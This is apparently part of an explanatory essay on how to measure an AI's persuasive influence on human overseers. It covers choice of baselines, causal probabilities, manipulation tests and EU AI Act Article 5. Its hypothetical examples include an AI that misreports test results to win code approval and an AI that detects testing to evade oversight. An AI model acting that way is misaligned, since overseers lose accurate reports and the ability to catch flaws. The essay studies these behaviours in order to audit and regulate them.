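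The control has another weakness. The persuasive chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. The control ratings started near the middle on average, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. A more direct check would be to compare the persuaded ratings with control ratings that were equally extreme at the start.

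### Control groups that someone had persuaded

A control group lacks only the thing an experiment is testing, so it may still be under a good deal of influence. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but one group saw no notice about it, another saw a label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's aim and instructions, including its instruction to hide that aim.

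Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group given no notice, by 13.1 in the group given the label and by 6.3 in the group given the chatbot's aim and instructions. The label had practically no effect compared with no notice, but the chatbot moved people in both groups by about 13 points. Someone who read only that the labelled group "did not differ from the control group" might think the chatbot was harmless.

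The label may have failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Between 98% and 99% of each group said afterwards that they had been, including those who saw no label. Comparing people who were told with people who were not was therefore almost the same as comparing two groups that knew.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that revealing the chatbot's aim cut its effect roughly in half. That fraction assumes that people's support would not have changed without any persuasion, which the study didn't measure. If spending a few minutes thinking about a policy raises support by 3 points, the chatbot's own effect would be 9.6 points with no notice and 3.3 with its aim revealed, so the notice would have removed about two-thirds of it. The difference between the groups is 6.3 points on either assumption. When a study has no group without the AI, differences between the other groups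 are safer to report than fractions of the AI's total effect.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compared persuasion by an AI with persuasion by information cards. It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. Everyone first stated a view. The control group then turned over cards with information that favoured one side, while the other groups talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which also argued for one side. One version of the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, while the other had the same kind of hidden goal but was told not to deceive people.

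These cards are a good baseline for measuring what an AI conversation adds to one-sided reading. Comparing the AI with them doesn't capture its whole influence, because people who read the cards may also have changed their minds. The study reports odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 here means that the AI was as persuasive as the cards, not that it persuaded nobody.

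On policy, both versions of the AI were more effective than the cards at strengthening people's views, reversing them and getting people to agree to sign a petition. The two versions did not differ significantly on these outcomes, although the version told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses and the other in 8.8%. On investments, both versions were more effective than the cards at changing views, and the version told to manipulate was more effective than the other at strengthening them.

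On health, the version told not to deceive people was less likely than the cards to strengthen their existing preference for a supplement. It could still have strengthened that preference compared with no information, just as the test report in the running example lowers approval relative to the summary but raises it relative to silence.

### Averaging over many placebos

Researchers who run survey experiments often give the control group an irrelevant text, called a placebo, so that both groups spend time reading. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, reviewed published experiments and found that researchers use placebos inconsistently. Researchers have little evidence to guide the choice, which can matter because even an irrelevant text can affect readers' mood or attention.

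Suppose a company gives its control group of overseers an unrelated article instead of an AI's summary. Approval is 50% after an article about gardening, 40% after one about a data breach and 57% after one about a successful product launch. If approval after the summary is 80%, the company will measure an influence of 30, 40 or 23 percentage points, depending on which article it picked.

Porter and Velez recommend using many placebos and averaging over them when researchers don't know exactly what side effects a placebo needs to match. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write 5,000 different placebos, and tried them in two experiments with 2,975 people. With J placebos, the summary's influence would be

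P(approve | do(M = summary)) − (1/J) Σ P(approve | do(M = placebo j))

Average approval across the three articles is 49%, so the influence is 31 points. The method adds little work, because each person in the control group reads only one text and the group doesn't need to be larger. It also prevents researchers from choosing the placebo that gives the result they want.

Averaging over many placebo texts removes the risk of picking one odd text, but not a bias that the texts share. In *Improving Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Crabtree and Marx measured the emotional tone of 1,083,750 potential placebos that GPT-2 had written from 4,335 opening phrases. They advise researchers to be cautious about using GPT-2 to write placebos. If a model's texts tend to be gloomy, and gloomy reading makes overseers stricter, then even 5,000 placebos will make the summary look more influential than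 it is.

An auditor can average over irrelevant articles because nobody cares how they differ, but silence, the default policy and a reference assistant are baselines for different questions, so averaging over them doesn't remove the need to choose. In the number puzzle, the default chatbot's discovery rate was about 10 points below the average for the other four. That figure hides the most useful findings, which are that the default did about as well as a chatbot built to confirm people's guesses and far worse than one that ignored their guesses. The gap also depends on how much weight each alternative gets. Adding a second confirming chatbot with the same result as the first would have shrunk it to 8.5 points.

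Averaging works well *within* a baseline. An auditor who wants to compare a summary with the AI's usual test report could write the report in twenty ways and give each reviewer one at random, so that the result doesn't depend on one awkward phrase. Salvi and colleagues similarly ran their chatbots on five models and gave each model equal weight in the results. They first checked that the models did not differ significantly, which is worth copying because an average can hide a version that behaves very differently from the rest.

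### A table for several baselines

Here is how a company might report the running example. Suppose it assigns 1,600 reviews at random to four equal groups and finds the same decision rates as before, with 80% of changes approved after the AI's persuasive summary. The table gives the summary's influence relative to each baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| What overseers received instead | Approved without the summary | Influence on approval | Influence on rejection | Influence on escalation |
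|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence: no message, and a note that chance removed it | 50% | +30 (24 to 36) | −5 (−9 to −1) | −25 (−31 to −19) |
| Default policy: the usual test report, in twenty wordings | 70% | +10 (4 to 16) | −15 (−19 to −11) | +5 (0 to 10) |
| Reference assistant: a list of flaws, in twenty wordings | 30% | +50 (44 to 56) | −55 (−60 to −50) | +5 (0 to 10) |

The first column describes each baseline fully enough for someone else to repeat it, including what the overseers knew about a missing message. Labels such as "control" or "neutral" would not be enough, because their meaning varies so much between experiments. The intervals assume that the reviews are independent, so they understate the uncertainty if the same few overseers handle most of the reviews.

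The company should also publish the approval, rejection and escalation rates for every group, so that readers can make comparisons it didn't think of. With Liu and colleagues' rates, readers can compare Claude arguing for a wrong answer with Claude arguing for the right one by subtracting one rate from the other. They couldn't do this with odds ratios alone, because the same odds ratio can correspond to different changes in the rate. Doubling the odds of approval raises a 10% approval rate to 18%, a gain of 8 points, but raises a 50% rate to 67%, a gain of 17.

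Separate baselines give less precise estimates than averaging does. With only two groups of 800 reviews, the company's estimate of the summary's influence relative to silence would have had a margin of error of about 4 points instead of 6. The table also contains nine differences, and the more differences a company calculates, the more likely at least one is to look important by chance. The company can reduce this risk by stating before the experiment which baseline and which decision matter most, such as silence and escalation if it is worried about losing second reviews.

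## From group averages to a single decision

Suppose an overseer in the company's experiment approved a change after reading the AI's persuasive summary, and the change turns out to have a security flaw. The company wants to know whether this overseer would have rejected it without the summary. The company can't tell from the average effect of 30 percentage points, because that figure comes from comparing different reviews. Nobody saw this overseer decide on this change without the summary, and repeating the review without the summary wouldn't help, since the overseer would still remember it.

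The same averages can also arise in different ways. In both of the groups below, 80% of overseers approve after the summary and 50% after silence:

| How the overseer would decide | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approve either way | 50% | 30% |
| Approve only after the summary | 30% | 50% |
| Approve only after silence | 0% | 20% |
| Not approve either way | 20% | 0% |

The summary made the difference in 30 of every 80 approvals in group A and in 50 of every 80 in group B. An experiment that shows each overseer only one message can't distinguish these groups.

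### What the averages rule out

The averages do set limits. Let p be the share of overseers who approve after the summary, q the share who reject under the baseline, and r the share who would do both. Everyone in r also belongs to p and to q, so r can't be larger than either. The share who would do at least one of the two things is p + q − r, which can't be more than 1, so r must be at least p + q − 1. Therefore

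max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ r ≤ min(p, q)

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give limits of this form for outcomes with two values, and report that experimental averages alone can't narrow them. The same reasoning works for escalation, with q as the share who escalate under the baseline:

| Baseline | Approve after the summary, would have rejected | Approve after the summary, would have escalated |
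|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 to 10% | 20% to 40% |
| The AI's usual test report | 0 to 20% | 0 to 10% |
| The reference assistant's list of flaws | 40% to 60% | 0 to 10% |

Compared with silence, the summary may never have turned a rejection into an approval, but it turned an escalation into an approval in at least a fifth of all reviews. A company worried about losing second reviews can rely on that figure without knowing anything more about its overseers.

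### Overseers whom the summary puts off

Group B includes overseers who would approve the code on its own but not after a sales pitch. They hide some of the summary's effect, because the average subtracts them:

difference in approval = share tipped into approving − share put off approving

If the summary leads nobody to reject who would otherwise have approved, the share of people it causes to approve equals the difference in approval rates: 30% compared with silence, 10% compared with the test report and 50% compared with the list of flaws. Without that assumption, these figures are minimums, and the shares could be as high as 50%, 30% and 70%, respectively.

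The assumption also narrows some of the ranges for rejection. Only 10% of overseers can now move into approval when the summary replaces the test report, so at most 10% can move from rejection to approval, instead of 20%. The range for the list of flaws shrinks from 40–60% to 40–50%, while the range for silence stays at 0–10%.

A stronger version of the assumption covers all four messages. Suppose that anyone who approves after the list of flaws would also approve after silence, anyone who approves after silence would also approve after the test report, and anyone who approves after the test report would also approve after the summary. Then 30% of overseers approve whatever they receive, 20% approve unless they get the list of flaws, 20% need at least the test report, 10% need the summary, and 20% never approve. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed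 Variables* (2026) studies assumptions of this kind for more than two treatments.

Separating overseers by type can show that the assumption is false. Suppose the summary raises approval from 15% to 95% among junior overseers, who make up half the total, and lowers it from 85% to 65% among senior overseers, who make up the other half. The overall rates are still 50% and 80%. But the summary must put off at least a fifth of the senior overseers, or a tenth of all overseers, so it must tip at least 40% of all overseers into approving, not 30%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a more general way to narrow such limits using partial knowledge of the causes at work.

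### Whether this approval depended on the summary

The company is asking about a change that an overseer did approve, so it needs a share of approvals and not of all reviews. Judea Pearl defined three probabilities of causation that keep such questions apart. For the summary and a given baseline, they are:

- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is the chance that an overseer would approve after the summary and not under the baseline. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains it as the chance that a randomly chosen person is a "Responder".
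- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an overseer who got the summary and approved would not have approved under the baseline.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that an overseer who got the baseline and didn't approve would have approved after the summary.

When chance decides who gets the summary, the probability of necessity is the share tipped into approving divided by the share who approve after the summary. It lies between 37.5% (0.30 / 0.80) and 62.5% (0.50 / 0.80) relative to silence, between 12.5% and 37.5% relative to the test report, and between 62.5% and 87.5% relative to the list of flaws. If the company asks specifically whether the overseer would have *rejected* the flawed change, the ranges are, in the same order, 0 to 12.5%, 0 to 25% and 50% to 75%.

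Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible only if exposure at least doubled the risk of harm. Doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity of at least one half, which suits a standard of "more probable than not". But a smaller increase doesn't show that the probability is below one half. Approval is only 1.6 times as likely with the summary as with silence, yet the probability of necessity could be 62.5%.

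Records from ordinary use can narrow the range a great deal if the AI chooses when to send its summary. Suppose that among 100 changes, it sends the summary with 50, of which overseers approve 35, and sends nothing with the other 50, of which they approve 45. The experiment showed that overseers would approve 50 of the 100 if none came with a message. The changes sent without a summary account for 45 of those approvals, so overseers would have approved only 5 of the other 50 if the AI had sent no summary with them. The AI therefore sent its summary mostly with changes that overseers would otherwise have rejected, and at least 30 of the 35 approvals after a summary, or 86%, depended on it.

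This calculation requires both sets of data to have the same mix of changes and overseers, and the overseers in both to interpret silence in the same way. Tian and Pearl illustrate the method with invented figures for a drug. From the experiment alone, the probability that the drug caused a user's death seems to be 12.5%, but adding records of who chose to take it raises the figure to 100%.

All these calculations assume that unrecorded circumstances, such as the overseer's mood, determine what each overseer would have done. If a decision depends partly on pure chance, there may be no fact about what this overseer would have decided, only a probability.

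### A second adviser in reserve

Suppose the company has a second adviser that sends the same summary whenever the first AI doesn't. The overseer would have approved either way, so the probability of necessity is zero relative to the first AI staying silent. Yet the overseer read the first AI's summary and acted on it. Philosophers call this preemption, as in the case of the two assassins. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that their probabilities are too crude for cases with several stages between cause and effect.

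Lewis's solution was to look for a chain of dependence. By the time the overseer is reading the first AI's summary, the second adviser has already decided not to send one. The approval depends on that reading, and the reading depends on the first AI's act, so the act caused the approval. This requires causation to be transitive, which the story of the dog and the bomb puts in doubt. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that Northcott denies that preemption refutes the simple view of causation as counterfactual dependence.)

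A structural causal model offers another way. Let A be 1 if the first AI sends its summary, B be 1 if the second adviser does, and D be 1 if the overseer approves. The equations are

B := 1 − A

D := max(A, B)

In the actual case, A = 1, B = 0 and D = 1. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives three conditions for an actual cause, which is a cause of one particular outcome:

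1. The proposed cause and the outcome both happened.
2. For some set of other variables, possibly empty, the outcome would not have happened if those variables had kept their actual values and the proposed cause had taken some other value.
3. No smaller part of the proposed cause satisfies the first two conditions.

The first AI's message meets all three. If we hold B at its actual value of 0 and change A to 0, D becomes 0. The second adviser's silence is not a cause, because with A = 1 the overseer approves regardless of B's value. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) applies the same definition to probabilistic models.

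A company deciding whether to switch off the first AI should still use the simple comparison, since the second adviser would take over and approval would stay the same. The comparison that holds the second adviser silent is for finding out what persuaded the overseer on this occasion.

If both advisers send the summary and the overseer reads both, neither message is a cause by itself. Without one message, the other would still have led to the approval, and Halpern's definition requires keeping the other message as it actually was. The two messages together are the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern's example is a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started alone.

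The same applies when an AI and a person act together. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) models a car with a distracted driver and an automatic assistant that brakes for an obstacle. The assistant's braking is a cause of there being no collision. Under the paper's equations, if the driver had been attentive and had braked too, the assistant's braking would have been only part of a cause.

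The verdict can depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose both advisers send summaries, but the overseer opens the first and never gets to the second. A model with only A, B and D can't distinguish this from the case where the overseer reads both, but adding variables for which messages the overseer opened separates the two cases. If the second message stays unopened, removing the first prevents the approval, so only the first is a cause. An auditor therefore needs a record of what the overseer read as well as what the advisers sent.

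Holding the facts fixed can also identify something as a cause when many people would say it isn't one. Suppose an AI posts a reply to a security objection that nobody has raised. A second program, instructed to raise the objection only if a reply is already there, then raises it. The overseer reads both and approves. With the objection held in place, removing the reply would lead to rejection, so the reply counts as a cause of the approval. But without the reply there would have been no objection, and the overseer would have approved anyway.

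*Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock 2007) discusses a poisoning story with this structure and suggests how it differs from ordinary preemption. In Hitchcock's view, people rely on plain counterfactual dependence unless explaining the chain of events requires something outside it. The second adviser's readiness to act when the first AI does nothing needs such an outside explanation, but the objection doesn't, because the reply triggers it. Halpern handles such cases by adding a ranking of normality.

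### Naming the alternative act and decision

Halpern's second condition asks only whether *some* other value of the cause would have prevented the outcome. If the AI could have sent a garbled file that led to rejection, that is enough to make its summary a cause of approval. *Contrastive Explanation*, by Tim Miller, builds a definition on Halpern's in which one has to name the alternatives. Sending the summary rather than nothing is a contrastive cause of approval rather than rejection if:

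1. Sending the summary is at least part of an actual cause of the approval.
2. The overseer did not reject the change.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, sending nothing would be at least part of an actual cause of rejection.
4. The actual and alternative values have nothing in common.
5. No larger set of variables meets the other four conditions.

Suppose the overseer would reject the change if neither adviser sent anything. The first condition holds by Halpern's definition, and the second and fourth are obvious. For the third, if we set both A and B to 0, the overseer rejects the change, but would have approved it if A had been 1. The fifth holds because B can't be added. Its actual value is 0, so the fourth condition would require an alternative value of 1, which leads to approval. The summary is therefore a contrastive cause relative to silence, but not relative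 to the usual test report if this overseer always approves after such a report.

Miller also states a theorem that changing all the contrastive causes to their alternatives brings about the alternative outcome. The backup case is a counterexample, at least if we don't let a decision count as its own cause. When the first AI sends nothing, the second adviser steps in and the overseer still approves. The proof leaves out the possibility that something already true, such as the second adviser's silence, stops being true when something else changes. A company shouldn't take "approved because the AI sent its summary rather than nothing" to mean that removing the AI would have led to rejection.

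### When one adviser outranks another

Contrasts also help when an overseer hears from two advisers at once but would follow only one if they disagreed. In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis describes a sergeant and a major who shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers know they must obey the major if the orders conflict. Lewis counts this as trumping, a kind of preemption in which only the major's order takes effect. Hitchcock regards it as a case of two sufficient causes, like the lightning and the match.

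The choice of alternative order shows why both views are tempting:

| Alternative order | Would changing only the major's order matter? | Would changing only the sergeant's order matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | No | No |
| "Retreat!" | Yes | No |

If the major had said nothing, the soldiers would have obeyed the sergeant, so the two officers look equal when the comparison is silence but unequal when it is a contrary order. Similarly, suppose a coding assistant and a security tool both recommend approval, and the overseer always follows the security tool when they disagree. An auditor who removes one recommendation at a time will find that neither affects the decision, but one who reverses them one at a time will find that only the security tool's does.

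### Removing one piece of information

When the overseer is a language model, an auditor can rerun the same review without the AI's message. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether information supplied with a question influenced a model's answer. The researchers get one answer with the information, then four without it. They count the information as influential if the first answer matches the one it pointed to and at most one of the other four does. They count it as non-influential if the first answer doesn't match, or if at least three of the other four do. They leave the case unscored if the first answer and exactly two of the others match.

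The rule works best for models that decide consistently across reruns. Suppose an overseer model approves a change after reading a summary, but would approve it half the time without one. The summary's score then depends only on how the four reruns happen to turn out, with a 31% chance that it counts as influential, a 31% chance that it counts as non-influential and a 38% chance that it goes unscored.

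Asking the model what influenced it is not a reliable substitute. When a user's suggestion had influenced the answer, nine of eleven frontier models reported this in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini reported it in 71% of cases, but it also reported being influenced in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller models on the results of the removal test. Training raised the models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their success rates on influential and non-influential information, from a range of 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Guessing scores 0.50.

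Under this definition, information that only reinforces an answer has no influence. This suits a company that uses the overseer as an independent check. An overseer model's approval adds its own evidence that the code is sound if the model would have approved the code without the summary, but not if it approved only because of the summary.

The same rule falls short if the company wants to know every effect the AI's messages have on its overseer. If two advisers send equally persuasive summaries, removing either one changes nothing, so both count as having no influence, even if the overseer would have rejected the change with neither. This problem didn't arise in Zhou and colleagues' tests with several pieces of information, because the pieces pointed to different answers. A summary that recommends a change but provokes the overseer into rejecting it also counts as having no influence, because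 the decision doesn't match the recommendation. And a summary might make an overseer who was already inclined to approve so confident that a colleague's later warning has no effect. Without the summary, that warning might have stopped the change, but a test that looks only at the first decision would miss this.

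## Judging influence by its means instead of by a baseline

All the measures so far compare the overseer's decision with an alternative. An auditor could instead look at how the AI tried to influence the overseer, and object only if it used false statements, pressure or tricks that exploit common errors of judgement. This seems to avoid having to choose a baseline.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give such an account for AI systems that write text. They call an output rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it is likely to convince people by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, in ways likely to undermine their decision-making.

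They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Outcome harm results from what people come to do or believe. Process harm results from manipulation itself, which damages people's ability to decide for themselves. On this account, rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still cause outcome harm. For example, an AI might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder.

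El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes vary between people. Advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is underweight. They also think people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong, and that manipulation is easier to tackle than outcomes, which have many other causes.

### A false summary and a true list of flaws

Suppose an AI reports in a summary that all 40 tests passed, when two failed. The overseer has already run the tests, considers the two failures harmless, and would have approved the change whatever the AI sent. The summary's influence on this decision is zero against every baseline. But it misrepresents the facts in a way likely to convince other overseers, so it is manipulative by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. This judgment is more useful because the company can act on it before a less careful overseer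 reads a similar summary.

In the opposite case, the reference assistant's list of flaws changes many decisions, so a penalty on influence relative to silence discourages the assistant from sending it. But if every flaw on the list is real and clearly explained, an auditor who looks at the means will find nothing wrong.

Judging influence by its means also works for an AI that sends the same false summary every time. The AI has no influence when measured against its own usual behaviour, but the summary is still false.

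However, an auditor who looks only at the means of influence can miss effects that a company needs to know about if it relies on second reviews. The AI's usual test report may be completely accurate, yet it prevents three-quarters of the escalations that would occur if the AI said nothing.

Counting manipulative tactics also doesn't show how much effect they have. In Google DeepMind's experiments on public policy, the AI told to manipulate people used far more of these tactics than the other version but wasn't significantly more persuasive.

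Many messages also mix good and bad means. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about health while shaming a client's body. If an AI's summary combines real test results with flattery, we can't tell from the text which of them won the overseer's approval. Only a comparison with a version without the flattery could show that.

### Biased compared with what?

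El-Sayed and colleagues' list of persuasive mechanisms includes changes to how a choice is presented. An AI can set a default, mention a number that sticks in people's minds, describe the same facts as a gain or a loss, or give only the favourable facts. But every presentation puts something first and leaves something out, so calling one biased seems to require an idea of a neutral one.

The statements "38 of the 40 tests passed" and "2 of the 40 tests failed" are both true and give the same information. Suppose that 74% of overseers approve after the first and 66% after the second. The 8-point gap shows that the wording matters, and an auditor can measure it without deciding which wording is neutral. But to say how much the favourable wording inflates approval, the auditor needs a third version to compare it with. If "38 passed and 2 failed" leads to 68% approval, the favourable wording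 adds 6 points and the unfavourable one subtracts 2. Someone could still object that the third version isn't neutral, because it mentions the passes first.

The definition of manipulation contains comparisons too. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a cognitive bias as a systematic error in judgement, which implies a standard of correct judgement. They also ask whether an output is likely to *degrade* people's decision-making, which depends on what that decision-making would otherwise have been like. If a tired overseer was about to approve a change without reading it, a flattering summary that names the riskiest files might improve their judgement of the change compared with no message.

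Omissions raise the same problem, because a summary of a long code change has to leave out almost everything. It can safely omit a renamed variable, but it is misleading if it omits a failed test. One explanation is that a fair summary would mention the failure. This makes the fair summary a standard of comparison, much like the careful person in negligence law.

Another explanation is that the overseer will wrongly conclude that no test failed. An auditor can check that belief against the test records without imagining a fair summary. But blaming the AI for the belief means claiming that the summary caused it. An overseer who always assumes the tests have passed would have believed the same thing if the AI had said nothing.

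### How far false statements settle the matter

Supporters of judging by means can reasonably reply that a false statement is false without any comparison between messages. If two tests failed, "all 40 tests passed" is false regardless of what the AI usually sends or what another assistant would have sent. Deceptive inflation, by contrast, depends on the choice of reference policy. The reply also applies to invented test results, made-up sources and an AI that pretends to be a human colleague.

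It doesn't cover flattery, pressure or a misleading selection of true statements. An AI that writes "the release will be late unless you approve this today" may be telling the truth and still putting improper pressure on the overseer.

The reply also shows only that the AI said something false, not that the falsehood influenced anyone, since an overseer may never have read that line. The claim that the AI won approval *by* making a false statement is causal, so it requires comparing the message with an alternative.

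Identifying the faulty means narrows the choice of baseline to summaries that differ only in the false statement. But such a summary could either report the two failures or not mention the tests. Suppose approval is 80% with the false statement, 71% with no mention of the tests and 62% with the failures reported. The false statement then adds 9 points compared with not mentioning the tests and 18 compared with reporting the failures. The larger figure is the better measure if the AI had a duty to report failures.

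### A law that uses both tests

The European Union's AI Act combines a test of means with a comparison. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break the ban down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
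2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which causes them to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken".
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

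Bad means alone are therefore not enough for the ban to apply. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm.

The Commission also may not count a system's incidental false statements as a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider has warned users and added safeguards. But nobody has to intend the manipulation for it to count. The Commission notes that an AI can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback.

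In one of the Commission's examples, an AI evades oversight by learning to recognise when someone is testing it, stopping its undesired behaviour during the test, and resuming it afterwards. The Commission treats this as a deceptive technique that may fall under the ban if significant harm is reasonably likely.

The Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, treats this link as a fifth condition in an article on this ban in its *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series.

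Authorities don't have to prove that the technique changed anyone's decision. Following EU consumer law, the Commission considers it enough that the technique is likely to distort the decisions of an average person in the group it affects. If an AI tailors its manipulation to individuals, authorities may consider a particular person instead. Harm doesn't count if it comes from outside causes that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee.

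The false summary that changed no decision could therefore still fall under the ban if such summaries were likely to mislead other overseers and cause significant harm. This might be so if the code controlled a hospital's drug pumps. An authority wouldn't have to show what a particular overseer would have done without the summary.

### What "otherwise" means

The Commission's guidelines compare people's decisions with at least three different alternatives. For manipulative techniques, the alternative is what people would normally have decided without those techniques. For deception, it is how they would have behaved without exposure to the AI system or its deceptive content. For distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, it is what they might have decided if they had been fully aware of the influences on them.

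These alternatives can give very different results. For the summary with the false statement about the tests, suppose the approval rates are as follows:

| What "otherwise" means | What the overseer would receive | Approval | Influence of the actual summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the technique | The same summary, with no mention of the tests | 71% | +9 |
| Without the AI's message | Nothing | 50% | +30 |
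| With full awareness | The actual summary, plus a notice that the AI gets rewards for approvals and misstates test results | 65% | +15 |

The choice of comparison matters legally. An overseer might approve after reading an AI's summary that contains a false statement, when they would also have approved without that statement but would have escalated if the AI had said nothing. The summary changed the overseer's decision, but the false statement in it did not.

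Removing only the technique fits the wording of Article 5(1)(a) best, because the impaired ability to decide has to cause the decision, and the technique has to cause the impairment. The Commission's other two phrases don't necessarily conflict with this. If a whole message is deceptive, removing the technique means removing the message. And the phrase about full awareness comes from a general account of manipulation, not from an interpretation of "otherwise". (The British experiment that revealed a chatbot's aim and instructions made a comparison of this kind.)

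This reading still leaves open whether to replace a false statement with the truth or with nothing. The Commission's description of an informed decision includes understanding the risks and benefits of each option, which favours the truth. The comparison would then be with the summary that reports the two failures, which gives an influence of 18 points.

An accurate message can also break the rule. The Commission cites a consumer-law ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that even accurate information may mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. To apply this to "38 of the 40 tests passed", an authority would need some idea of what a fair presentation looks like. The list of flaws is an easier case. If the assistant is open about its purpose and the flaws are real, the list should count as lawful persuasion, however many decisions it changes.

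### Little enforcement so far

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

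Later developments have mostly concerned other rules. In May 2026, *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identified two cases before the Court of Justice, both about Article 86, which deals with explanations of decisions involving AI. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first formal requests for information that the EU's AI Office sent to developers, in August 2026, about safety, security, copyright and training data.

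*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left the ban on manipulation unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans began to apply on 2 December (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). No court appears to have decided what "otherwise" means in Article 5(1)(a).

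A newer proposal, the EU KIDS Act, puts more weight on means. The Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would require providers of AI companions open to children to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider could test for harm that emerges only over time. Such a test would also need a comparison group, and its result might depend on whether the children in that group used a less affectionate chatbot or none.
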